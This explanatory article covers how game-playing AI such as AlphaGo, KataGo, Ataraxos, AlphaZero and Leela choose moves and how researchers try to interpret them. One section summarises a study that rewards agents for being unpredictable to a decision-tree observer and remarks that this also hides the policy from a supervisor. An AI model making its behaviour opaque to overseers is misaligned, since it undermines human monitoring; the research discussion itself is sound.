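### How the search came to choose it

AlphaGo combined two kinds of network with search, which means looking ahead through possible moves before choosing one. A policy network gave each move a probability, and a value network estimated the chance of winning from a given position.

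On its own, the imitation network won only 11 percent of its games against Pachi, an older Go program without deep learning. DeepMind improved a copy of it through self-play, meaning games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. After more than a million games, the improved policy beat Pachi 85 percent of the time. It then played another 30 million games against itself, and the value network learned to predict the winner from a single position in each game. The value network therefore estimates the chance that this policy would beat itself from a given position. Ideally it would estimate the chance of beating the strongest possible opponent, but nobody has data for that.

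Dean puts the number of positions in a full search at about 10³⁶⁰, from roughly 250 choices at each of 150 moves. AlphaGo's method, Monte Carlo tree search, examines a tiny part of this tree and decides along the way which part. In slightly simplified form, each simulation has three steps:

1. From the current position, the program follows the move with the highest Q + u, again and again, until it leaves the part of the tree it has already explored. Q is the average result of earlier simulations that tried the move, and u is a bonus for exploring.
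2. It scores the new position with the value network, and also by playing a quick game to the end with a faster, cruder policy.
3. It uses the score to update Q for every move along the path.

When its time is up, the program plays the move that the simulations tried most often. The bonus is

u = cP√N / (1 + n)

where P is the imitation network's probability for the move, N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, n is the number that have tried this move, and c is a constant.

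As an invented example, suppose c is 1 and the program has run 10,000 simulations. The usual move has a probability of 0.4, and 9,000 simulations have tried it, with an average result of 0.50. Its bonus has shrunk to 0.4 × 100 / 9,001, or about 0.004. An untried, strange move with a probability of 0.0001 has a bonus of 0.0001 × 100, or 0.01. If untried moves also start with an average of 0.50, the program now tries the strange move, although its probability is 4,000 times lower. If the result is 0.55, the strange move's total becomes 0.555, against 0.504 for the usual move, and further simulations try the strange move as long as its results remain good.

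Thore Graepel, one of AlphaGo's main authors, thinks people misunderstand move 37 when they treat it as a flash of machine intuition. In an essay that 机器之心 summarises, Graepel points out that the policy network alone would never have chosen the move, and that a search of thousands of branches was needed to find that it led to a better ending. Brute calculation could not have found the move either. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions per second and judged them by rules written by people. In Go, the worth of a stone may only become clear dozens of moves later, so the search needed networks to guide it and to evaluate the positions it reached.

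Graepel values the search tree as a record of everything the program considered, which researchers can inspect. This record makes AlphaGo less opaque than an Atari agent, which has none. However, the tree has thousands of branches, and the scores at their ends come partly from a value network whose weights are as hard to interpret as any other network's. AlphaGo chose move 37 because Black did better after it in the continuations the program examined, but the program can provide only numbers to explain what makes those continuations good for Black.

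### Winning by one point

Some of AlphaGo's moves puzzled observers for a simpler reason. Its training rewarded wins and penalised losses, regardless of the margin. But Go players usually judge a position by counting points, so they see a move that gives points away as a mistake.

Suppose a program is ahead and must choose between two moves. If either move fails, the program loses by the same margin it would have won by if the move had worked.

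| Move | Chance of winning | Margin if it wins | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 99% | 1 point | 0.98 points |
| Ambitious | 95% | 20 points | 18 points |

To an observer counting points, the quiet move gives up about 17. A program that maximises its chance of winning chooses that move because the ambitious one is five times as likely to lose the game. AlphaGo won the first game of its 2017 match against Ke Jie, then the world's top player, by half a point, a margin that gave little idea of the difference in strength.

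When such a program is behind, the same objective leads it to take large risks. If solid play wins 2 percent of the time and usually loses by three points, while a wild attack wins 10 percent of the time and usually loses by forty, the program will choose the attack. This may partly explain the series of poor moves AlphaGo made after Lee's unexpected move 78 in game four of the 2016 match, before it resigned.

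KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, also takes the score into account. A Chinese newspaper report, 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), contrasts AlphaGo, which played safe once it was ahead, with KataGo, which keeps trying to increase its lead. Even a small weight on the score can change a decision. In the example above, the quiet move is better by 0.04 in winning chances and worse by 17.02 in average points, so any weight above 0.04 / 17.02, or about 0.0024 per point, reverses the choice. (KataGo's actual formula gives less and less credit for each further point, which keeps it from risking a won game for a huge margin.)

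The score matters most when the game is lopsided. If a program has almost no chance of winning, its action gaps may shrink to a fraction of a percentage point, which makes its choices as arbitrary as many of the Atari agents' were. Counting points widens these gaps again, so the program keeps playing sensibly when it starts well behind, as in a handicap game.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player in the world, played three games against KataGo in Seoul. He had a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points, and five hours per game, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds and could not calculate during his turns. Even so, few expected him to win the series. According to 羊城晚报, he had never beaten an AI program in practice with two stones and needed three to have a chance.

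Shin lost the first game on July 17. KataGo's second stone, the third move of the game, completely surprised him, and he said afterwards that two moves had wiped out all his preparation. He thought of asking to restart the game. He had hoped to be about 13 points ahead by the middle of the game, which he thought would be enough to win, but his lead gradually shrank although he made no clear mistakes in the opening. On move 90 he made a slight error, which KataGo exploited at once. That forced him to try to capture a group of white stones in the centre, and he failed.

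Two days later Shin won by 4.5 points after 299 moves. He had chosen an opening called Mi's flying dagger, a long and complicated standard sequence that settles a large area early. This left less of the board to fight over, so KataGo had fewer chances to catch up, according to the newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He had spent more than a month preparing the plan, writes the Korean columnist 정 (2026) in *알파고 이후 10년, 다시 만나는 인공지능과 인간*. The middle game was still difficult, and for a while he thought he was losing. IT之家's *韩国棋手申真谞再战围棋AI KataGo，受让两子扳平比分* (2026) reports that he was the first professional to beat KataGo with a two-stone head start in an official game.

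KataGo opened the third game differently. Shin answered solidly, avoided complicated fights and waited until move 80 to attack. He won by 11.5 points, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). The headline of PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* omits Shin's two-stone handicap, without which nobody would have expected him to be competitive.

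### Learning from an opponent that gives no reasons

Shin's preparation for game one failed as soon as KataGo left the sequences he had studied. The plan for game two depended much less on guessing individual moves. KataGo gains ground when many hard decisions remain, and a player can learn that from its results without understanding how it chooses moves. Playing a standard sequence also helps, because both sides' good moves are largely known until it ends. Still, three games are weak evidence for any strategy, and Shin lost the first even though he was careful to avoid fights in that game too.

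羊城晚报 describes another disadvantage of playing a stronger, opaque opponent. A human rival who starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended may be bluffing or have overlooked something, but when an AI program does the same, its opponent is almost certain that it has a good continuation and hesitates to test it. This trust rests only on past performance and is usually justified, but it also lets the program's mistakes go unpunished. KataGo does make some, since researchers have found ways for even amateurs to beat it.

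Professionals now study with AI every day, and Shin reportedly does so for more than ten hours a day. His moves match the program's suggestions 37.5 percent of the time, compared with an average of 28.5 percent. These figures measure how closely he follows the program but not whether he understands it. A matching move may be memorised, and many of his other moves may be almost as good as the program's choice.

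Players disagree about how much such study has helped. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, a 2023 article by Minkyu Shin and colleagues, argues that human experts play better than they did before AI. The competitive Go player TuesdayBornWhale (2025), in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, disputes this, reading the article's data as showing a minimal effect. If that is right, people have learned little about how to find the strongest moves from a decade of access to them.

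### When the best move is a random one

In Go both players see the whole board, so there is always at least one best move, and a player loses nothing by choosing it every time. This isn't always true when information is hidden. The simplest example is matching pennies, in which two players each secretly choose heads or tails. The first wins a point if the coins match, and otherwise the second does.

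If the first player chooses heads with probability p and the second with probability q, the first player's average gain per round is

(2p − 1)(2q − 1)

If p is 0.6, a second player who notices can always choose tails, so that q is 0, and the first player loses 0.2 points per round. Any other bias can be exploited in the same way. Only p = 0.5 makes the expression zero whatever the opponent does. At that point neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

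A player who follows this strategy needs to hide only their next choice, because an opponent who knows the complete rule, "heads half the time", will still guess right only half the time. The player has a reason for choosing heads half the time, but only chance explains why they chose heads in a particular round.

Even the right frequency can be hard to guess. Suppose that two heads now win the first player three points, two tails win one, and a mismatch loses two. The first player should choose heads less often than tails, even though heads has the larger prize, because the opponent will tend to avoid heads. If the first player chooses heads with probability p, the average gain is 3p − 2(1 − p) = 5p − 2 when the second player chooses heads, and (1 − p) − 2p = 1 − 3p when the second player chooses tails. The first player is safest where the two are equal, at p = 3/8, and there loses an eighth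 of a point on average whatever the opponent does. At p = 1/2, an opponent who always chose tails would raise the average loss to half a point.

Stratego has the same structure on a huge scale. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks on a 10-by-10 board, and wins by capturing the opponent's flag. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players see the two ranks, and the lower-ranking piece usually leaves the board. If a player advanced boldly only with high-ranking pieces, every bold advance would give the rank away, so the player must sometimes advance low-ranking pieces boldly too. Whether a bluff works depends on how often the player would have made the same move with a strong piece. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements of the pieces, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em poker.

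### Ataraxos

DeepMind's earlier Stratego program, DeepNash, reached the level of human experts but not of the best players. It learned an approximate Nash equilibrium through self-play and did not use search. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that existing search methods could not handle so many possible hidden arrangements.

Ataraxos, a program described in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025), went further, winning 15, losing 1 and drawing 4 of its 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. If the two had been equally strong and the games independent, the chance of Ataraxos winning at least 15 of the 16 games that weren't drawn would have been about 0.03 percent. The games were not independent, however, because Niemeijer could learn from one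 to the next. Later, visitors to the 2025 world championship played 40 games against Ataraxos and won two.

Ataraxos learned from scratch, with one network to arrange the pieces and another to move them. When information is hidden, plain self-play tends to cycle between strategies. In matching pennies, if the first player shows heads too often, the second switches to tails, the first follows, and the second returns to heads, so neither settles on playing each side half the time. Sokota and colleagues reduced this cycling by rewarding variety in the arrangements and penalising the move network for straying too far from random moves. They also limited how much each update could change the networks. The penalties and updates were large at first and shrank during training. When the researchers relaxed the penalties too quickly, the program improved fast, then lost its variety and often became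 easy to exploit.

The main training run took a week on 16 graphics processors and covered 163 million games. The total cost, including this run, was a few thousand dollars. A third network, which Sokota and colleagues call a belief network, then learned from the finished policy's games to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. It makes search possible by letting the program concentrate on likely arrangements instead of considering all of them.

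Before each move, Ataraxos draws a set of possible arrangements from the belief network. For each candidate move, it plays the game forward from these arrangements, with the move network choosing moves for both sides, and averages the estimated values of the positions it reaches. It shifts probability towards the moves with higher averages, limiting the shift as in training, then picks a move at random according to the new probabilities. Against Niemeijer, it looked 40 moves ahead in 1,000 simulations and took about 1.26 seconds per move.

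The match lasted three weeks so that Niemeijer had time to look for weaknesses. According to the game archive, AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, he knew that the program played a fixed strategy and would not adapt to him. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, considered this a large handicap for the program. However, the strategy fixed only the probabilities of moves. Studying past games could reveal the program's tendencies, but not which pieces it was bluffing with in the current game. A fixed strategy would be a serious weakness in a player who always made the same move in the same position.

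### Training a policy to be hard to predict

Ataraxos is unpredictable because good play in Stratego requires it. Shymanski, Nivison and Sen (2026), in *Surrogate-Augmented Deception in Reinforcement Learning (SAD-RL)*, instead made unpredictability part of the reward. After every training episode, they fitted a small decision tree to what the agent had just done. Researchers often use such trees to explain policies, because a tree is a short list of yes-or-no questions that people can read. Here the agent lost reward when the tree predicted its actions well. The reward at the end of an episode was

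[(1 − λ)R + λ(1 − 2A)] × (H − T)

where R is 1 for success and −1 for failure in the simpler of their two tests, A is the share of actions the tree predicted correctly, and λ sets how much unpredictability counts. H is the maximum length of an episode and T the step at which it ended, so early success counts for more.

With λ = 0.8, an agent that succeeds after 40 of 100 steps gets a reward of (0.2 + 0.32) × 60, or about 31, if the tree predicts 30 percent of its actions. If the tree predicts 90 percent, the reward is (0.2 − 0.64) × 60, or about −26. Running out of time scores 0, so at this setting a success that predictable scores lower than a failure.

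In this test an agent crossed a grid to a goal while an observer tried to block its path with obstacles. Agents most often combined success with unpredictability at λ = 0.8. When λ was 1, success itself no longer counted, and agents began to sacrifice it for unpredictability. In the second test a "minnow" had to get past a "shark" that always steered straight at it. The ordinary minnow took a fairly direct route. One trained with λ = 0.5 swam briefly towards the shark, then curved away in a slight wave and slipped past.

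Shymanski and colleagues checked whether the agents were simply acting more randomly. They added noise to an ordinary minnow until its actions were as varied as those of the λ = 0.5 version, and the tree still predicted the noisy minnow better than the λ = 0.5 version. Among agents trained with the same λ, randomness and unpredictability were almost unrelated. The policies had apparently learned patterns that small trees represent poorly.

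This protection is weaker than the coin in matching pennies, which no model can predict. An opponent with a larger tree or a neural network might find the pattern, and Shymanski and colleagues tested only shallow trees and opponents that did not learn. The method also makes the agent harder for its human colleagues to understand, because a decision tree that fails to predict the policy for a rival will also fail for a supervisor.

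### Foreseeing the win but not the moves

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge ran into a general form of this problem when he tried to write about a character of superhuman intelligence. To work out what the character would do, an author would have to be just as intelligent. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the idea to chess. Anyone who could predict every move Kasparov would make could play as well as Kasparov by making those moves. A weaker player therefore cannot predict them all, but can still be confident that Kasparov will win.

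The argument holds even if observers fail to predict only some of the stronger player's moves. Someone who foresees 98 percent of a champion's moves will miss two or three in a game of 120 moves, and those few may decide the game. Most of a much stronger player's moves can look ordinary, as most of AlphaGo's did.

Failing to predict a player's moves is no evidence that the player is stronger, since a beginner who flips a coin at matching pennies is as unpredictable as anyone. In Go, a move that no expert expected may be a strong one, like move 37, or a mistake.

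Predicting the winner requires separate knowledge, mostly of past results under similar conditions. Before the series in Seoul, people in the Go world thought Shin would do well to win a single game. At the start of game three, 观察者网 put his chance of winning at 99 percent. The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to. If the 99 percent came from a Go program, as such figures usually do, it was an estimate of how often Black would win if both sides played like the program. The pessimists were predicting how often Shin himself would win, and they had little to go on except earlier handicap games, which KataGo had mostly won easily.

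KataGo is free to download, so a club player can run it during a broadcast and foresee many of its moves. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's reasoning, which implies that the player should then be able to play as well as KataGo. They can, by copying moves from the screen, as the person who placed AlphaGo's stones in Seoul did. The skill belongs to the player and the program together, so the player loses it without the program.

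Even with a copy of the program, an observer cannot predict every move. A different time limit or faster hardware changes how far the search gets, which can reverse the order of two nearly equal moves. Shin had spent thousands of hours with AI programs and was still surprised on the third move. He could examine only some of the possible openings beforehand, and he had no computer to consult during the game. Ataraxos would be harder to predict, even with a copy, because it draws its moves at random from a set of probabilities. An observer could use the copy's probabilities to play as well as the original without knowing which move the original would draw next.

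Foreseeing a move this way doesn't explain it either. In *Cognitive Ecstasy*, the chess player Shahade (2026) compares watching a game alongside a computer's evaluation to watching poker with everyone's cards face up. The viewers "know" more than the players and risk mistaking this for getting better at the game. Shahade recommends admitting that one could not have found the computer's move, then working backwards from it to see why it is good.

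## Chess: how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people can learn

A chess player who tries to work out the reason for a computer's move learns about one position at a time. Researchers at DeepMind tried to draw more general lessons from AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess entirely through self-play. They first searched its network for ideas that people already had, and found many. Later they searched for ideas that people lacked and showed examples to four grandmasters, who then matched AlphaZero's choice of move more often. It is uncertain how much of this improvement came from learning the ideas, and how much of the network's knowledge anyone could teach.

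AlphaZero combines one network with the same kind of tree search as AlphaGo. From a chess position z₀, the network computes a probability for each move and an expected result v, which ranges from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The network has 20 blocks of layers between its input and these outputs, and each block adds a correction to the numbers it receives.

### Reading a concept with a linear probe

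A probe is a simple model trained to read a chosen concept from an embedding. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, define a concept as any rule c that assigns a number to a position, such as 1 if the player has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Their probe for the embedding z_d of block d is a weighted sum:

g(z_d) = w · z_d + b

For yes-or-no concepts, a further function squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. Training chooses w and b to minimise

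Σ (g(z_d) − c(z₀))² + λ Σ |wᵢ|

over as many as 100,000 positions from human games. The second term pushes most of the weights to zero, so the probe relies on few units. AlphaZero's own weights stay fixed throughout.

The three-unit toy network from the first section shows how a probe can miss information that an embedding contains. At the input (0.6, 0.5), the embedding is (0.1, 0.1, 0). A probe with weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and a constant of 0.5 returns 0.6, which is exactly x₁. At (0.5, 0.6), the embedding is (0.1, 0, 0.1), and the same probe returns 0.55 instead of 0.5. The embedding still determines x₁ there, but the probe would need different weights to recover it. A low probe score therefore doesn't prove that a network lacks a concept.

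A high score can also mislead, because the probe may have computed the concept itself. For example, the difference in the number of pawns is a simple sum over the input, so a probe can compute it from the raw board without any network. Even an untrained network can raise a probe's score, because its random layers produce thousands of new combinations of the inputs.

As controls, McGrath and colleagues trained the same probes on the raw input and on the untrained network. They also trained probes on random labels, which a probe can match only by memorising them, and these probes all scored zero on new positions. For concepts with a range of values, the score is r², which is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error from always guessing the average. If a probe scored 0.75 on a trained layer, 0.30 on the raw input and 0.35 on the untrained network, only the 0.40 above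 the higher control score would be evidence of something the network learned to compute. The layers can put the information in a position into a form that a probe can extract with a weighted sum, but they cannot add to that information.

### Human concepts in a network that never saw a human game

The researchers probed for 116 concepts they had programmed themselves and for the components of Stockfish 8, a conventional engine whose programmers wrote formulas for ideas such as king safety. The probes detected many of these concepts with high but imperfect accuracy. Their scores for many concepts stayed low until about 32,000 of the million training steps, then rose quickly. Within the trained network, scores typically rose through the first ten blocks and then levelled off.

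McGrath and colleagues predicted v, AlphaZero's judgement of a position, from the concepts alone to see which ones were related to it. Material (the pieces each side has) and space mattered by 2,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility began to matter only after 8,000, and their weights grew substantially from 32,000. When the researchers used only piece counts, the implied piece values approached those in beginners' books after 128,000 steps.

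Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author, described AlphaZero learning concepts in a similar order. Before seeing the other results, he compared games between versions from different stages of training. He found that the version from step 16,000 evaluated material crudely, and that the main improvement between steps 32,000 and 64,000 was in king safety.

A concept can be readable from AlphaZero's network without affecting its play. Probes could read Stockfish's "imbalance" score from the early layers but not from the last block, and the score contributed almost nothing to the prediction of v, AlphaZero's evaluation of a position. Probes show correlations, so they cannot by themselves identify what causes a move.

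Much of the network remains unexplained. The levelling off suggests that the later blocks either select moves or compute features outside the researchers' list. A separate method split each layer's activity into recurring patterns without using human concepts, and most of the patterns it found in the later layers remain unexplained. Some of Stockfish's concepts became harder to read from the network as AlphaZero grew stronger.

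Move preferences also differed between training runs. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black has two popular replies on the third move that many experts consider equally good. One trained network gave one of these replies a probability of 93 percent, while another gave the same reply less than 6 percent. As with the Atari agents, some strong preferences may result only from chance differences in training.

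### Finding concepts without names

A probe needs a person to define the concept first, so it can't find an idea that no person has had. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, instead looked for directions in the embedding that separate good plans from worse ones. Their method has five steps:

1. Find positions from AlphaZero's games where two late versions of the network prefer different moves. The versions differ by 75 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, so the stronger would be expected to score about 61 percent against the weaker.
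2. Take from the search tree the line of play AlphaZero prefers and an inferior line. Discard pairs that the search rated about equally.
3. Find a vector v that scores the better line higher at every step.
4. Keep the vector only if its examples can teach another network.
5. Keep it only if it fits AlphaZero's games better than human games.

Step 3 solves the problem

minimise Σ |vᵢ| subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every step t

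where zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the embeddings after t moves of the better and the worse line. Minimising the sum of the weights' sizes favours vectors with few non-zero entries. (A vector of zeros would satisfy the formula as printed, so a program needs some way to exclude it, such as requiring a margin.)

Suppose an embedding has three units, the margin is 1, and the better line's embedding minus the worse one's is (0.5, −0.1, 0) after one move and (0.5, 0, 0.6) after two. The vector v = (2, 0, 0) has the smallest sum of absolute weights that meets the margin, and it scores the better line 1 higher both times. The third unit also separates the lines after the second move, but it gets zero weight because the first unit is enough.

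When a good plan works by preventing something, the researchers reversed the inequality. They also added inferior lines that branch off later in the preferred line, which makes it harder for an irrelevant vector to satisfy every condition.

They looked for concepts in two late layers where AlphaZero's games produced more independent directions than grandmasters' games, with 8,269 versus 7,857 in one layer and 6,771 versus 6,544 in the other. AlphaZero's games did not produce more independent directions in the raw positions.

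### Filtering for teachability and novelty

For each candidate concept, Schut and colleagues collected other positions in which the vector separated AlphaZero's preferred line from an inferior one. Their student was the latest training version of AlphaZero that matched the final network's top move in fewer than 20 percent of these positions. They trained it to imitate the final network on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. They trained a control student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

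Students that studied examples of a concept improved more than control students on new examples of it. They also improved more on random positions, so part of the benefit was general. The teachability filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidate concepts.

The novelty filter rebuilds each remaining vector from k directions taken from human games, then from k directions taken from AlphaZero's games. The novelty score is

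(error with human directions) − (error with AlphaZero's directions)

and it had to be positive for every k tried. This removed another 27.1 percent. Of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

A positive score means the idea is easier to express in terms of AlphaZero's games than in terms of human games. Grandmasters may still know the idea but seldom choose it.

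### Four grandmasters, before and after

The four participants had all held world championship titles. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts without help. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. Finally, they tried to solve new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last phases at random and never told the players which concept a puzzle illustrated. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

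| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. But if the 13 concepts are the units of analysis, the standard error must be at least 0.3, because each concept's score changed by a whole number of puzzles. The gain is then less than three standard errors above zero, and it comes from only four people.

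The larger weakness is that the article describes no control group, so general practice could account for some of the gain. A useful control group would have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles before taking the same final test, like the control student in the network experiment. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the study phase may have primed the players to look for complex, counterintuitive moves, though they think players at this level do so anyway. They call the result a proof of concept.

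Even if the players learned the concepts, nobody can yet explain them briefly. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to the natural square e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black to attack it by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6, and only then retreated to e3. The pawn move weakened Black's king just enough for White to give up the queen several moves later and come out ahead. In a second puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move and later sacrificed a pawn in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues say it is unclear exactly what the two plans have in common. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four, so examples can make AlphaZero's moves somewhat more predictable without making the network less opaque.

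*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, offers another explanation for the missed moves. Strong players already know the idea of provoking a weakness. But in the bishop puzzle, White is better with Black's pawn on h6 and much worse with it on h7, which a player can discover only by calculating the whole sequence. The grandmasters may have known the concept but calculated less accurately than AlphaZero, missing a move somewhere in the variations.

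### Calculation inside the network

AlphaZero's network, as well as its search, seems to do some calculating, which makes knowledge harder to separate from calculation. McGrath and colleagues already had a hint of this when they examined the 12 positions where their probe most overrated White compared with Stockfish's evaluation. In every one, Black was about to lose the queen in an exchange. They suspected that the network had learned to anticipate exchanges because AlphaZero's search sometimes stops halfway through one.

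Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether the network in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, looks ahead internally. They switched off the program's search and studied the network alone. The network has 15 layers and keeps a separate embedding for each of the 64 squares. It was trained to match the results of an earlier model's tree search, so looking ahead internally would have helped.

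The researchers selected 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, the embedding of h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, although no piece moves there until two moves later.

To test whether the network uses this information, which a probe cannot show, Jenner and colleagues used activation patching. They ran the network on a slightly altered board, copied the embedding of one square into a run on the original board, and measured the effect on the correct first move. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log-odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Patching the most influential unrelated square lowered the log-odds by only 0.55 on average,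 which would reduce the same probability to 37 percent.

They also found one component that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting one number in it to zero lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, even though there are about 1.5 million such numbers.

Finally, they trained a probe that starts from the embedding z_a of the square where the first move lands and gives every square y the score

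(U z_y) · (V z_a) + c

where U and V are learned tables of weights. The square with the highest score was the third move's destination 92 percent of the time. The same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network managed 15 percent, so the probe wasn't doing the work itself.

These results come from hard puzzles with one clear solution, and Jenner and colleagues do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position. They also followed only a single line of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extends the finding to positions up to seven moves ahead and presents evidence that the network processes several lines, although this varies greatly with the position.

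### Solutions the network finds and discards

Look-ahead does not always determine the move Leela plays. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied Leela's final move-choosing stage to the embeddings of earlier layers to see what move the network would make if it stopped there. Using criteria like those of Jenner and colleagues, they counted 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which a middle layer had the right move but the full network played another, and 23,601 solved ones.

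Patching and probing gave similar results on the forgotten puzzles, so the look-ahead was working. Most of the correct moves were checks or captures, and 87 percent of the puzzles involved a sacrifice. In 68 percent of cases, the network played a quiet move instead. Yet in 97 percent of cases, its value estimate was higher for the position after the correct move than for the one after the move it chose.

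Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to the late layers' preference for safe play, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these positions. When they altered the embeddings to counteract that preference, the network solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. Someone who found the winning sequence with a probe would have had good evidence that the network computed it, but would have wrongly predicted that the network would play it.

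### What the filters leave open

If the concepts in the grandmaster study are representative of what AlphaZero's embedding contains, an expert could learn much of what looks alien in the network from suitable puzzles. The concepts came from late layers, where the earlier probes had explained least, and grandmasters' scores improved on most of them after only four examples each.

But the researchers had removed more than 98 percent of the candidate concepts before any grandmaster saw one, and they kept those that a network could learn from a small set of examples. The grandmasters' success with these concepts is therefore weak evidence that people could learn the others. The researchers also searched only for sparse, linear concepts and assumed that one concept explains a plan, so they may have missed knowledge spread over many units or plans that depend on several ideas at once.

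Candidates could be discarded for reasons other than being too hard for people to learn. Some described ideas people already have, and others applied to only one position. The filter also tested whether a network could learn from the examples, and people and the network might differ in which candidates they can learn. The study therefore supports the claim that people can learn some of AlphaZero's unusual plans, but it doesn't estimate what proportion. Estimating that would require teaching people a random sample of candidates, including some that failed the filters, and comparing the results with a control group. Look-ahead would make even that proportion hard to interpret, because a person can understand every idea in a long sequence of moves and still be unable to calculate it during a game.

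### Did Go professionals understand the moves or copy them?

Go offers a much larger, uncontrolled experiment, since strong programs have been freely available to players since 2017. To find out whether professionals had improved, Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million of their moves from 1950 to 2021. They scored each move as

100 − (win rate after the program's best move − win rate after the human move)

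with win rates in percentage points. A professional whose move lowers the estimated chance of winning from 55 to 52 percent scores 97. Shin and colleagues found that decisions improved significantly after the arrival of superhuman programs. Moves never seen before also became more frequent and more closely associated with good decisions. They suggest that AI encouraged players to abandon tradition and explore.

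TuesdayBornWhale objects that the improvement appears only in the first 60 moves of games that usually last about 240. Professionals play much of the opening from memory, using standard sequences for each corner. They could have raised their scores by memorising the sequences the program plays most often, without getting better at the later decisions that usually settle a game.

Shin and colleagues had tested the memorisation explanation and rejected it, partly because decisions still improved after a game reached a position not on record. TuesdayBornWhale replies that this test suits chess, where the whole board matters to each decision, but not Go, where the corners hardly interact early on, so two memorised corner sequences can combine into a board that nobody has seen. In one of TuesdayBornWhale's own games, the position at move 7 matched none in a database of 80,000 games, but both players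 had memorised every move they played up to move 36.

Other evidence makes it likely that AI caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment in which Korean players serving in the army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. It also cites research in which younger players gained considerably more than older ones. Neither finding shows whether players understood the programs' moves or copied them, since both require access to a program and younger players may simply memorise more. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes that the share of human moves matching a program's has risen steeply since 2017, but copying would also produce this rise.

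The scoring formula also weighs the same mistake differently depending on the state of the game. On TuesdayBornWhale's computer, changing White's compensation for moving second from 7.5 points to 6.5 lowers White's chance of winning from 60 to 44 percent on an empty board. A one-point mistake in the opening can therefore count as 16 points on the scale, but the same mistake may count for almost nothing once one side is far ahead. A fairer test would measure how many board points players lose per move after move 60, and compare players who had studied with AI to players who had not.

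## Sokoban: odd behaviour explained by the network's own planning

Researchers have found look-ahead in a chess network, but nobody can yet explain how the whole network chooses its moves. They have come closer to a full explanation with a smaller network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. This network often took actions that looked pointless but turned out to give it time to complete a plan. Researchers can now read that plan square by square and change it.

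In Sokoban, an agent moves around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto marked targets. It cannot pull boxes, so to move one away from a wall, it would have to stand where the wall is. A box in a corner is therefore stuck, and unless that corner is a target, the level can no longer be solved. One careless push at the start can cause this.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network on 900,000 levels, each with four boxes and an 8-by-8 playable area. Unlike AlphaGo, the network had no built-in search and no model of the game's rules. It received a picture of the board, chose a direction and learned from the reward. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99 percent of the test levels. An agent built to simulate future moves solved 84 percent.

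The network is recurrent, meaning it carries numbers over from one move to the next. Each of its three layers holds 32 grids of numbers, called channels, with the same layout as the board. Before every move, the network makes three passes, called ticks, through all three layers.

Guez and colleagues found that the trained network solved about 5 percent more of the medium-difficulty levels when they made it stand still for a few steps at the start. They took this as a sign of planning, but their evidence came only from the network's behaviour.

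### Why the agent walks in circles

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy of the network and noticed that the agent sometimes walked in a loop without touching a box. A loop leaves the board unchanged, and each step lowers the agent's score by 0.1 points. The team recorded 13,702 of these loops on medium-difficulty levels, and most began within the first five moves.

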